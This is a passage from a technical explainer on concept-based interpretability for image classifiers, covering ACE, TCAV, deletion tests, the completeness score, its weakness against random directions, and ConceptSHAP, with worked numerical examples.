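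Users of ACE also have to tell apart several concepts of one class, which is harder than spotting an odd image. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues tested this with 41 people in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). Given a highlighted region and five ACE concepts, participants chose the matching concept only 43% of the time (chance is 20%).

### Deleting and inserting concepts

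Ghorbani and colleagues ranked each class's concepts by TCAV score and tested the ranking by changing the images. In concept deletion, which they call "smallest destroying concepts", they removed the top concept's regions, then the next concept's, and so on, and recorded the network's accuracy after each step. In concept insertion, or "smallest sufficient concepts", they started without any of these regions and added them in the same order. If the ranking is right, accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

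They used 1,000 validation photographs from the 100 classes, cut each one into segments as before, and assigned every segment to the concept with the most similar examples. Adding the top five concepts gave about 80% of the original accuracy. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the photographs it had classified correctly. For comparison, they added and removed the concepts in random order and in reverse order.

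This is more direct evidence of importance than a TCAV score, because it measures how the network's actual predictions change. But five concepts can cover a large part of a photograph, and any classifier will fail if most of the object is missing. Suppose a network recognises 90% of police vans. One method finds a "whole van" concept that covers 60% of the picture, and deleting it lowers accuracy to 10%. Another finds a "logo" concept that covers 3%, and deleting it lowers accuracy to 50%. The first method looks better if we compare the accuracy lost per concept deleted, although the second found a much more specific concept.

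Vielhaben and colleagues therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They add that even a steep fall in accuracy can be uninformative, because a method could produce one by treating the entire object as one concept, which would show no more than an ordinary saliency map does.

What replaces the deleted region also affects accuracy. Training images don't contain grey holes, so accuracy may fall because of the hole rather than the missing concept. Vielhaben and colleagues instead fill the gap with an algorithm that continues the surrounding image. They don't test insertion, because the algorithm would have to generate most of the picture. Grobrügge and colleagues do, and in their insertion test ACE's accuracy was close to random.

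*FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) deletes and inserts concepts in the activation instead of the image. This avoids leaving grey holes in the image, but an activation with one concept removed may also be unlike any that a real photograph produces.

ACE is also at a disadvantage in these later comparisons because it has only one TCAV ranking for the whole class, while the newer methods rank concepts separately for each photograph. For example, ACE's ranking stays the same when a van's logo is hidden. Some of its poorer results may therefore come from the ranking rather than the quality of its concepts.

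### Stitched images and basketball jerseys

Ghorbani and colleagues then tested whether the network needs the concepts to be arranged correctly. For each class, they made 100 images by placing examples of the four most important concepts at random positions on a blank background. The network classified more than 80% of these images correctly for 20 classes, including "zebra" and "liner", and more than 40% for over half of the classes. Chance is one in 1,000, or 0.1% (the paper gives 0.001%, apparently writing the fraction 0.001 as a percentage).

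The network recognised surprisingly many of these images, given that they look nothing like photographs. The result agrees with earlier findings that image classifiers depend heavily on texture and local detail. However, the coarsest segments may contain a whole small object, in which case the stitched image preserves the arrangement of that object's parts. The test also does not show that the network ignores arrangement in ordinary photographs, where it is available.

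ACE also revealed associations that people might not have thought to test. For "carousel", the lights mattered more than the seats. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of 50 training photographs, so the network could have learned to use jerseys as a sign of basketball. Images stitched together from jerseys were also enough for the network to predict the class. Explaining why jerseys are such a useful sign would also require knowing how often they appear in other classes, since a feature that is equally common in every class can't help the network choose between them.

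### Later versions of ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE sometimes returns incoherent concepts, though never among the five most important ones for any of the 100 classes. It can also return near-duplicates. In one class, it returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts, all with similarly high scores. The network may represent the three differently, or k-means may have split one concept into three.

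Other researchers have since changed how ACE obtains its regions and feeds them to the network. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (Posada-Moreno, Kreisköther and colleagues, 2023) adapts ACE for industrial quality control. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) combines square crops with factorisation, which describes each activation as a weighted sum of concepts. HU-MCD (Grobrügge and colleagues) adds image segments to MCD.

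| Method | Regions | How they reach the chosen layer | Remaining drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Superpixels | Surrounded with grey and stretched to full size | Unnatural images, loss of scale |
| SPACE | Square patches | Copied side by side to fill the image, without resizing | Artificial seams between the copies |
| CRAFT | Square crops | Enlarged to full size, with no grey | Loss of scale |
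| HU-MCD | Masks from a segmentation network | Masked inside the network, without resizing | Some surroundings get through the first layer |
| Yeh and colleagues; MCD | Positions on the activation grid | As part of the whole, unaltered photograph | Blocky regions that may not match objects |

### Segments that ignore the network

SLIC uses only colour and position, so its segments needn't correspond to anything the network has learned. Posada-Moreno and colleagues point out that superpixels are especially unsuitable when the important feature is an edge. SLIC tends to cut along a crack or the rim of a hole, which separates the feature from the surroundings that make it recognisable.

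K-means also restricts each segment to one cluster, as Fel and colleagues note, so a striped awning must count as either stripes or an awning. Factorisation can instead give the same crop a high value for both.

HU-MCD replaces superpixels with masks from the Segment Anything Model, a network trained on masks that people had checked or drawn. This makes the regions easier for people to recognise, but the masks still don't depend on the classifier under study. MCD and the method of Yeh and colleagues avoid this by clustering or learning directly from patch activations, but their regions follow the network's grid, and Grobrügge and colleagues find the resulting blocks ambiguous.

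### Grey padding and lost scale

Stretching every segment to the same size lets ACE recognise a concept at different scales. In one class, it grouped two car windows although one was twice as large as the other. But size can matter, as in quality control, where a hole in a metal part may be a defect only if it is large.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues tested ACE on a task with a known answer. They trained VGG-16 to tell cracked concrete from sound concrete, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Cracks are the only notable feature in these photographs, so they should get a high score. In three runs of ACE with different settings, only 20% of the concepts showed cracks, and most of those scored close to 0. The highest score for any concept was 0.61. In each of two runs, SPACE found only one concept, cracks, with a score of 1.0.

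A score near 0 would mean that cracks count against the class "cracked", which is implausible for such an accurate network. Posada-Moreno and colleagues blame the segmentation, padding and resizing, but SPACE changes all of these and the clustering at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The choice of layer may also have exaggerated the contrast. They used the dense layer just before the softmax, where a single CAV tends to score either 0 or 1 because the rest of the network is linear or nearly so.

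The random photographs used for TCAV are another possible cause. ACE compares stretched segments on grey with whole, normal photographs, and a linear classifier can separate them by the grey and the blur alone. The CAV may then point partly towards "stretched image on grey", and the TCAV score will partly measure how the network responds to that. High classifier accuracy wouldn't rule this out. The usual significance test wouldn't either, because the effect is consistent across random sets.

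SPACE addresses this by making the random images the same way as the concept images, using square patches from other classes. Both sets then have the same seams and differ mainly in content. This seems a sensible precaution for any method that passes cut-out regions to TCAV, and it would be easy to add to ACE.

CRAFT avoids grey padding by using rectangular crops that fill the image. Fel and colleagues argue that crops are less unnatural than padded segments because modern classifiers often see crops during training. HU-MCD passes a mask through the network along with the image and discards activations that depend only on the hidden area. It leaves the first layer unmasked to preserve the outlines of small objects. It also shrinks masks that cover more than a quarter of the image, because the edge of a large background region could reveal the object's shape.

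### What ACE throws away

ACE keeps at most 25 × 40 = 1,000 segments per class. If SLIC produces the full 7,250, trimming discards about 86% of them before ACE drops any clusters. Many of the discarded segments overlap or resemble the ones ACE keeps, so the share of information lost may be much smaller. But ACE doesn't measure this loss, so the user can't tell from its output whether the remaining concepts account for the network's predictions.

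The rules for dropping clusters can also remove something important. They are meant to exclude things like a patch of grass that appears in only one photograph of a police van. But if 2% of the photographs in a class carry a watermark that the network has learned to use, a sample of 50 will contain one such photograph on average, and ACE will probably discard the watermark too, even though someone checking the network for hidden shortcuts would want to know about it.

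The fixed number of clusters has a similar effect. K-means works best when clusters are round and their number is known, and neither is guaranteed here. SPACE uses OPTICS, which finds dense groups of any shape and doesn't need their number in advance. HU-MCD bases the number of clusters on the average number of segments per photograph.

Neither choice measures what is missing. That requires a completeness score, like those of Yeh and colleagues and MCD. Like ACE, HU-MCD ignores clusters with 50 segments or fewer, according to the supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), but it reports the completeness of the rest. Grobrügge and colleagues note that CRAFT has no completeness measure.

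### One class at a time

ACE analyses each class separately, so it finds stripes once for zebras and again for every other striped class, with no link between them. In *ConceptExplainer*, Huang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) ran ACE on 143 random ImageNet classes with a different network, GoogLeNet, and got 1,211 concepts. At that rate, all 1,000 classes would give about 8,500.

To make the collection manageable, they clustered the concepts across classes. This grouped stripes from "zebra" with stripes from "lionfish", and white fur from "white wolf" with white fur from "Samoyed". Such shared features may explain why a network confuses two classes. This is only a partial fix because ACE still finds and scores each concept within its own class, so a concept too rare to be kept in any single class is also missing from the combined results.

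Separate scores can't explain how the network chooses between two classes either, since wheels may raise the ambulance score just as much as the police van score. Huang and colleagues show a photograph of a police van that GoogLeNet mistook for an ambulance. They had to compare the concepts of both classes in that photograph to find that the ambulance concepts had slightly more influence.

ACE selects photographs by their label, so its analysis of "police van" leaves out a bus that the network mistakes for one. CRAFT selects them by the network's prediction, so it includes such mistakes. MCD lets the user use photographs from one class or from the whole training set, and Yeh and colleagues learn one set of concepts for all classes.

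## The completeness score of Yeh and colleagues

Yeh and colleagues' accuracy-based completeness measures how much a whole set of concepts leaves out, which ACE doesn't do. They give the head of the network only the concept scores and count how many photographs the head still classifies correctly. If accuracy barely falls, the scores contain most of what the head needs, but if it falls to the level of guessing, they lack something essential.

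The completeness score works for any concepts that are directions in one layer's activations, including those found with TCAV or ACE. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that the score has an advantage over deletion tests because it leaves the photographs unaltered.

### From dot products to a score

For each patch of a photograph, the method takes the dot product of the patch's scaled activation with each of the m concepts and sets any product below the threshold β to zero. It then scales the resulting vector of m numbers to length 1.

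Suppose the concepts are "tyre", "logo" and "asphalt", and β is 0.2. A patch with dot products 0.6, 0.45 and 0.1 becomes (0.6, 0.45, 0) after thresholding and (0.8, 0.6, 0) after the last scaling. A second patch with dot products 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 becomes (0.3, 0, 0) and then (1, 0, 0). The second patch resembles a tyre only faintly but gets the higher tyre score. Yeh and colleagues add the last scaling for numerical stability, but it keeps only the mix of concepts in a patch and removes how strongly the patch matches them.

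The head takes a full activation as input, so it can't use these scores directly. The recovery map g turns them back into a full activation. For VGG-16 with ten concepts, g takes 49 × 10 = 490 scores and produces 49 × 512 = 25,088 numbers. Yeh and colleagues use a two-layer network with 500 hidden units for g. If g processes the whole grid at once, as the definition allows, it has about 12.8 million weights. Training adjusts these weights and keeps the head fixed.

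The rest is arithmetic. Let A be the accuracy of the original model, A′ the accuracy of the head when it reads the recovered activations, and a the accuracy of random guessing. Then

completeness = (A′ − a) / (A − a)

where A′ is the accuracy with the best possible g. Take a model with 50 equally common classes and an accuracy of 0.90. Guessing is right 1 time in 50, so a = 0.02. If the head reaches 0.86 from the concept scores, completeness is (0.86 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.84 / 0.88 = 0.955.

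Subtracting chance accuracy is meant to give a useless set of concepts a score of 0. This works when the classes are equally common. But suppose 90% of the lesions in a skin cancer data set are benign, and the model is 95% accurate. A recovery map that ignores the concepts and always produces an activation the model classifies as benign leads to the right answer 90% of the time. If we set chance at 50%, the score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89 instead of 0. For unbalanced classes, a better baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class.

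The first version of the measure had no recovery map. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, projected each activation onto the span of the concepts and passed the result to the head. They then compared the loss, a measure of prediction error, before and after the projection. That version has nothing to train, so two analysts with the same concepts and images would get the same number. But the head may predict poorly from a projected activation even when the useful information is still in it. A recovery map g can fix this, but the score then depends on how well g works.

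### Concepts that work only together

Yeh and colleagues illustrate the score with exclusive or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. Suppose m concepts each appear independently in half of the inputs, and the model outputs the XOR of all of them. Someone who knows every concept but one still can't predict the output, because the missing concept is as likely to flip it as not. The recovered accuracy is then 0.5, the same as chance, so completeness is 0, and adding the last concept raises it to 1.

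TCAV misses these concepts because it measures the slope for one concept at a time. With two concepts a and b, a smooth function that matches XOR is a + b − 2ab, and its slope with respect to a is 1 − 2b. The class consists of the inputs with output 1, which are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The slope is +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1). It is positive for half of the class, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the neutral value, and the significance test would discard concept a. The same happens for b, and for every concept when there are more than two, even though each one is needed to determine the output.

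A conference reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this XOR example more pathological than typical. A subset of concepts usually gives partial information, and the reviewer wanted a score that reflects this. The reviewer noted that the completeness score does, but that the XOR example doesn't show it. The reviewer also worried that if a set of concepts is worthless until the last one is added, an algorithm that searches for concepts step by step can't measure its progress.

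For the simplest case, one yes-or-no concept and a model with two outputs, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives the recovered accuracy exactly. Code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, and let q be the share of inputs that have the concept. Then

A′ = ½ + ½ (q |E₁| + (1 − q) |E₀|)

where E₁ is the model's average output on inputs with the concept and E₀ its average on inputs without it. (The formula counts agreement with the model's outputs, whereas Yeh and colleagues count correct labels.) Suppose 40% of the inputs have the concept, and the model outputs "yes" for 90% of those and 20% of the others. The averages are 0.8 and −0.6, so A′ = ½ + ½ (0.32 + 0.36) = 0.84.

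Now suppose the model outputs "yes" for 60% of the inputs without the concept. The second average becomes 0.2, and A′ falls to 0.72. Always guessing "yes" would also be right 72% of the time. The concept raises the chance of a "yes" from 60% to 90%, but knowing whether it is present doesn't improve accuracy, because the best guess is "yes" either way. Information improves accuracy only if it changes the best guess, so a single concept can have a large effect on the model's output without changing the score.

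### The score for a single class

The per-class score measures how far the concepts suffice for a single class, such as zebras. It replaces A′ and chance in the numerator with their values for images of that class, but keeps the overall score's denominator and the recovery map trained on all classes. The average of the class scores, weighted by the number of images in each class, therefore equals the overall score.

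However, a class score is hard to interpret by itself. In the 50-class example, a class that the head recovers with 98% accuracy scores (0.98 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1.09, and a class recovered with 70% accuracy scores 0.77. If the original model also classifies only 70% of the second class correctly, using the concepts has lost no accuracy on it, and the 0.77 reflects how hard the class is. Comparing the recovered accuracy for a class with the model's own accuracy on that class is a better way to judge whether concepts are missing.

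### When principal components are the best concepts

Completeness resembles the older problem of summarising many numbers with a few. The standard method is principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. When a linear map rebuilds activations from their dot products with m vectors, the first m principal components give the smallest total squared error.

Yeh and colleagues proved that these components also maximise a form of completeness, under narrow conditions. The head must preserve distances, so that any two activations are exactly as far apart as their outputs. The model must give every validation image the perfect output, 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. The input must consist of a single patch, the concept scores must be plain dot products, and g must be linear. The score must use squared error instead of accuracy.

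The proof uses the fact that principal components minimise the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Because the head preserves distances, they also minimise the distance between the original and recovered outputs. The original outputs equal the labels, so the components also minimise the distance between the recovered outputs and the labels. This form of the score is higher when that distance is smaller.

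Yeh and colleagues call the assumptions "extremely stringent", and a small example shows why they matter. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first tracks brightness and ranges from −10 to 10. The second is +1 for zebras and −1 for horses, whatever the brightness, and the head uses only its sign. Nearly all the variation is in brightness, so the first principal component is the brightness direction, but as a concept it has a completeness of 0. The second direction has almost none of the variation and a completeness of 1. This head doesn't preserve distances, and neither does the head of VGG-16, which reduces 25,088 numbers to 1,000. The completeness score differs between the two directions because it depends on what is needed for the prediction.

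### Labels, the head and the freedom of g

The score is meant to explain the model, but its formula compares the recovered predictions with the true labels rather than with the model's predictions. In the example with accuracies of 0.90 and 0.86, the model is wrong on 10% of the images and the recovered version on 14%. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the two could agree on 96% of the images. If the errors don't overlap at all, they agree on only 76%. Completeness is 0.955 in both cases, but in the second the concepts reproduce none of the model's mistakes, which are often what an analyst wants to understand. Other versions of completeness compare the recovered outputs with the model's own.

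Because g learns from labels, it can raise accuracy above the model's. Suppose the network confuses some police vans with ambulances although its activations contain enough information to separate them. g can learn to turn those vans' concept scores into typical police van activations, which the head then classifies correctly. If accuracy rises to 0.92, completeness is 0.90 / 0.88 = 1.02. In the 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues compare the procedure with retraining part of the model.

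Yeh and colleagues keep the original head instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores. They say that the completeness score then takes account of the model's architecture and weights, and that g takes less computation to train than a new classifier. The first reason holds only if g is limited. Suppose the head assigns at least one activation to every class. An unlimited g can then work out the best guess at the class from the concept scores and output a stored activation for that class, so the head returns the class g chose. The best possible A′ is therefore the accuracy of the best possible classifier of the concept scores, for any such head. The 2022 chapter describes the best possible A′ in the same terms.

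An unlimited g could score even higher on a finite set of validation images. If no two images have identical concept scores, g can be a lookup table that returns, for each image, an activation that the network classifies correctly. The recovered accuracy is then 1, and completeness in the 50-class example is 0.98 / 0.88 = 1.11, even for one arbitrary concept. A completeness score is therefore meaningful only for a stated kind of g, fitted on different images from those used to measure accuracy, so in practice the 500 hidden units are part of the score's definition.

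Reviewers noticed this early. One listed five choices that the method depends on: the architecture of g, the number of concepts, the weights in the training objective, the layer, and the threshold. The paper carefully discussed only the weights. The reviewer also objected to the advice to move back through the layers until the user is happy, because that is hard to quantify. The authors' response satisfied this reviewer, who raised the score, and according to the recommendation to accept, the early doubts about the method were convincingly addressed. The completeness score still depends mathematically on g, however well g is chosen.

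A trained g can also perform far worse than the best possible g. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested a version of the measure on concepts whose quality they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 retrained to recognise the roughly 100 object categories of the Caltech-101 data set, and worked at the last layer, where the head is linear. They gave each class one concept, which was the direction of the class's own weight vector in the "perfect" setting and an arbitrary direction in the random setting.

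The recovered predictions matched the model's for only 9.0% of images in the perfect setting, but 97.6% in the random one. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that the measure fails a basic sanity check, since random concepts should score worse.

The set-up explains part of this. According to the supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025), g had 500 hidden units and was trained on the model's output probabilities instead of the true labels. It also received one concept score at a time, for one class, whereas Yeh and colleagues gave g the scores of all concepts together. Still, a nearly perfect g existed for the perfect concepts. If the class weight vectors are linearly independent, as 100 vectors in 2,048 dimensions normally are, there is an activation u whose dot product with each weight vector equals that vector's length. A map that returns u times the concept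 score reproduces every class score exactly. Training evidently didn't find this map, so the 9.0% is a failure of optimisation. A low completeness score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts lack information.

Despite the 97.6% accuracy, the recovered class scores in the random setting were off by 168 on average, compared with 2 in the perfect setting, and the ranking of the classes had almost no correlation with the model's ranking (0.02). Accuracy doesn't detect these errors because it measures only whether the top class is right.

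Kumar and Ahuja also object to g on principle. They argue that if it takes a trained network to get from the concepts to the prediction, a person looking at the concepts has no better way to do it. They prefer a weighted sum that uses the importance scores from the explanation itself. This is a fair demand on an explanation meant for people, but whether a reader could use the concepts needs a separate test, because completeness measures whether the concepts contain the information. If the output is the XOR of two concepts, for example, the concepts determine it completely, but no weighted sum of the separate concepts can reproduce it. Their alternative also applies only to the last layer, and many concept methods work on earlier layers.

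Some later papers use "completeness" for a simpler quantity. In *GCExplainer* (2021), which explains networks that classify graphs, it is the accuracy of a classifier that predicts the label from the concept assigned to an input. The suggested classifier is a decision tree, which replaces both g and the head, and the definition doesn't subtract a chance level. Because of these differences, scores from that paper aren't comparable with Yeh and colleagues' scores.

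### What ten concepts retain

The completeness score keeps each concept's value at every grid position. The last convolutional stage of VGG-16 has 49 positions, so g receives 490 numbers for ten concepts. The head can learn to use the concepts' arrangement, such as a tyre-like patch at the lower left, another at the lower right and a logo between them. A completeness of 0.95 for ten concepts can therefore depend on spatial information that a user who sees only a short list such as "tyre, logo, window" doesn't have.

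Even ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 combinations, enough in principle to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes its own code. Real concept scores are noisy, so the comparison is rough, but it makes high accuracy from 490 numbers less surprising.

The reviewer who questioned the XOR example asked whether it would make sense to average the grid, or take its maximum, before computing concept scores, so that ten concepts would give only ten numbers. An analyst could compute completeness with and without this step, and the gap would indicate how much the network's accuracy depends on where the concepts are. This is interesting because the stitched images in ACE's experiments suggested that arrangement often matters little. The grid size also changes from layer to layer, so scores for ten concepts at two layers may rest on very different amounts of information.

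### Why random directions can be complete

With enough concepts, completeness no longer depends on what the concepts are. Leave out the threshold and the final scaling, as the 2022 restatement of the score does. Let d be the number of channels, and let C be the table whose m rows are the concept directions. The scores of a patch with activation φ are then

s = Cφ

If m = d and no direction is a weighted sum of the others, C has an inverse, and φ = C⁻¹s. Let g multiply the scores of each patch by C⁻¹. The head then receives exactly the activation it would have received anyway:

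h(g(s)) = h(C⁻¹Cφ) = h(φ) = f(x)

Every prediction is unchanged, so A′ = A and completeness is 1.

A two-dimensional example shows this. Take the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (3, 4). The scores are 3 and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The first score gives the activation's first number, 3, and the second score then gives the other, (5 − 1.8) / 0.8 = 4. This works whether or not the directions represent concepts such as stripes and wheels. Directions drawn at random from a normal distribution are linearly independent with probability one, so 512 random directions are fully complete for VGG-16's last convolutional stage.

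The threshold weakens this result but doesn't remove it. Yeh and colleagues set β to 0 for their animal photographs, which erases only negative dot products. Adding the opposite of each direction recovers them, since a dot product of −2 with c is a dot product of 2 with −c. So 2d directions are enough to recover every dot product. The final scaling then loses the length of each patch's activation but keeps its direction. The higher thresholds used for the other data sets (0.2 and 0.3) destroy information because they erase small values of either sign. This is a modest argument for a threshold, although the head may classify correctly without exact recovery.

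Far fewer than d directions may be enough. The activations of a trained network don't fill their space evenly. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, consider activations that lie in a flat subspace with r dimensions. Let U hold r perpendicular directions that span the subspace, and let P hold at least r random directions. Each activation is φ = Uz for some list z of r numbers, so its scores are s = PUz. Solving for z gives

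φ = U(PU)⁺s

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which solves such equations even when there are more scores than unknowns. If VGG-16's patch activations lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random directions would recover them exactly. For activations on a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem by which enough random projections approximately preserve the distances between points. The number needed depends on the surface and can be well below d.

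They study post-hoc concept bottleneck models, which put a layer of concept scores behind a frozen network and train a new classifier on top. The recovery map and the old head together serve the same function as that classifier, so the argument also applies to the completeness score. *VLG-CBM* (2024) gives a result for intermediate numbers of concepts in such models. When a linear classifier on random concepts has to imitate a linear classifier on the full activation, its expected squared error falls linearly with the number of concepts and reaches zero at d, the dimension of the activation, so d/2 random concepts leave about half of the error.

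Accuracy recovers sooner than squared error, because the right class only needs the highest score. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck with 64 random concepts reached 90% accuracy, and with more concepts it approached the accuracy of a linear classifier on the full activation. The paper's design arranges small bottlenecks in a tree, so each decision can use only a few of the concepts. With the same 64 random concepts in total, it reached 75%. Restricting how the classifier combines concepts evidently lowers the accuracy that random concepts can reach, but 75% is still high for meaningless concepts.

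Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem in their 2022 chapter, which notes that even a random direction produces scores with predictive information. The chapter also gives an example of concepts that are meaningful but wrong. For a network that tells even digits from odd ones, detectors for "4" and "5" help predict the answer, but no one would call them the reason for it.

### Reading a reported score

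A completeness score therefore needs a comparison with random directions. The random set should match the discovered set in number of concepts, layer, threshold and grid, and its recovery map g should have the same size and training. If ten discovered concepts score 0.955 and ten random directions score 0.93, the choice of directions accounts for very little of the score. If the random directions score 0.40, the discovered ones have captured something specific to the task. Several random sets are better than one, because the directions and the training of g vary from run to run.

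The completeness score should also be plotted against the number of concepts, m. Any method will approach full completeness as m grows, so a single value at a large m can't separate good methods from bad ones. The curve is most informative where m is small. A method that reaches 0.9 with ten concepts when random directions need 200 has found a much shorter description of what the head uses. Kumar and Ahuja plot such curves for their own measure and suggest choosing the number of concepts at the point where the curve flattens.

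Yeh and colleagues plot completeness against the number of concepts for their method, ACE, k-means, principal components and a version of their own method that ignores completeness during training. These baselines are useful, and the last one tests whether the completeness term has any effect. But none of them is a set of random directions, so the curves rank the methods without showing how much completeness m random directions would achieve.

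Even with these controls, completeness can't be used to select the concepts that people would recognise. For example, rotating the concepts "stripes" at (1, 0) and "wheels" at (0, 1) gives (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), each of which mixes stripes and wheels. Without the threshold, a recovery map can undo the rotation, so both sets have the same best possible score. Yeh and colleagues noted in the first version that completeness depends only on the span of the concepts. They treat this as an opportunity, because a method can search the many equally complete sets for one that people can understand.

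Yeh and colleagues address this by adding an interpretability term during training, alongside completeness. The term favours concepts that lie close to a group of actual patches and differ from one another. Random directions would do badly on it, because the patches nearest to a random direction needn't have much in common. Using a separate term for interpretability is sensible, but it affects which concepts the method finds, and the completeness score of the finished set still includes whatever any m directions would have achieved.

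Yeh and colleagues suggest that if a set of concepts has very high completeness but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. This is possible, but a large enough set of random directions would also be complete and make no sense to people, even if the network relied only on simple concepts such as stripes. The suggestion is plausible only if the discovered concepts have clearly higher completeness than the same number of random directions, and a search for understandable concepts with equal completeness has failed.

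## Learning concepts that raise completeness, and ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues also use completeness to find concepts. They adjust a set of concept vectors by gradient descent until the head classifies well from the concept scores alone. They add two terms to the training objective to make the concepts easier for people to recognise. A second measure, ConceptSHAP, divides the completeness of the finished set among its concepts.

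### The training objective

Accuracy is a poor target for gradient descent because a tiny change to a concept vector usually changes no predictions. The method instead maximises the logarithm of the probability that the head assigns to the correct label. Suppose a small rotation of the "tyre" vector raises the probability of "police van" from 0.50 to 0.60. Accuracy may stay the same, but the log-probability rises from −0.69 to −0.51, so gradient descent can still improve the vector.

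The full objective, averaged over the training inputs, is

log h_y(g(s(x))) + λ₁ · closeness − λ₂ · overlap

Here s(x) stands for the concept scores of all patches, g is the recovery map, and h_y is the probability of the correct label y. Closeness is the average dot product between each concept and the K patches nearest to it. Overlap is the average dot product between different concepts. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on these two terms.

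Each training step changes the concepts and g together and leaves the network fixed. Yeh and colleagues write that once this joint training converges, g is at least locally optimal for the final concepts, so it does not need refitting after every change to them. On one graphics card, finding the concepts and computing ConceptSHAP took about three hours for the animal photographs described below, and less than 20 minutes for each of the other two data sets.

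The likelihood term has a precedent in supervised topic models, which describe a document as a mix of topics and predict its label from the mix. Patches correspond to words, and concepts to topics. An exact calculation would average the prediction over all assignments of patches to concepts, but the method makes one prediction from the average assignment. The same reviewer thought this approximation extremely poor unless the assignments vary little. This objection weakens the probabilistic interpretation of the objective, but one can still maximise the objective and judge the concepts by other tests.

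The closeness term is meant to help a user learn what a concept is by looking at its nearest patches. Suppose the two patches nearest to the concept (1, 0) have activations (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Their dot products with the concept are 1 and 0.8, which average 0.9. If the concept turns to (0.95, 0.32), halfway between the patches, both dot products become 0.95. The term therefore pulls a concept towards the average direction of its nearest patches, much as k-means moves a centre to the mean of its cluster.

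Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average class size. The animal data have about 538 training photographs per class, so K would be about 269. But training runs on small batches, and K shrinks in proportion. For a batch of 500 photographs from 50 equally common classes, K is 5.

The overlap term is meant to keep concepts apart, but it only weakly discourages duplicates because it averages over pairs. For example, if four concepts in two dimensions are (1, 0) twice and (0, 1) twice, two of the six pairs have a dot product of 1 and the other four have 0, so the overlap is 0.33. Four different concepts, (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), have an overlap of 0.63, so the term penalizes them more than the duplicates. This may partly explain why so many of the animal concepts were near-copies of each other.

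| | Synthetic shapes | Animals with Attributes | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5-layer convolutional | Inception-V3 | 4-layer convolutional |
| Network's accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Training / test inputs | 48,000 / 12,000 | 26,905 / 2,965 | 37,500 / 12,500 |
| Concepts | 5 | 70, then 53 | 4 |
| λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Threshold β | 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |

The weights for the animals are a hundred times larger because a deeper network is harder to optimise, and keeping the concepts interpretable required stronger regularisation. The exact values had little effect on completeness, which stayed above 0.9 on the animals for weights between 2 and 20, and above 0.93 on the shapes for weights between 0.05 and 0.3.

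Yeh and colleagues generally recommend the largest weights that still keep completeness high, usually above 0.95. An analyst who follows this rule will nearly always report a high score, because they would have chosen different weights if the score were low.

### Dividing the score with ConceptSHAP

ConceptSHAP is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. Imagine that the concepts join the set one at a time. Each concept raises completeness by some amount when it joins, and its ConceptSHAP is the average of that amount over all possible orders. With η(S) for the completeness of a subset S, the share of concept i among m concepts is

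shareᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i.

Suppose "tyre" alone has a completeness of 0.5, "logo" alone has 0.3, and the pair has 0.9. If "tyre" comes first, it adds 0.5 and "logo" adds 0.4. If "logo" comes first, it adds 0.3 and "tyre" adds 0.6. The averages are 0.55 for "tyre" and 0.35 for "logo", which sum to 0.9.

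If the output is the exclusive or of two concepts, the first concept added raises completeness by 0 and the second raises it by 1, so each gets a ConceptSHAP score of 0.5 when averaged over both orders. This score means that each concept provides half of a complete explanation, whereas a TCAV score of 0.5 is neutral.

Four properties single out the Shapley value, and no other rule has all of them:

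- Efficiency: the shares add up to the completeness of the whole set.
- Symmetry: two concepts that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares.
- Dummy: a concept that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: the shares for the sum of two scores are the sums of the shares for each score.

Additivity lets us compute a concept's share class by class. Using the per-class completeness score in the same formula gives the concept's share for a class such as "squirrel" or "rabbit", and the average of these shares, weighted by class size, is the concept's overall share.

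A concept's share depends on the other concepts in the set. Suppose a method finds "tyre" twice, and completeness is 0.6 with either copy or with both. Each copy then gets a share of 0.3, half of what a single "tyre" would get. A low share can therefore mean that a concept is redundant rather than unimportant, which is why it matters to remove duplicates before computing the shares. A simpler method is to leave out one concept and record the loss in completeness, but this would give both copies 0. In their 2022 chapter, Yeh and colleagues note that the causal concept effect is a leave-one-out measure of this kind.

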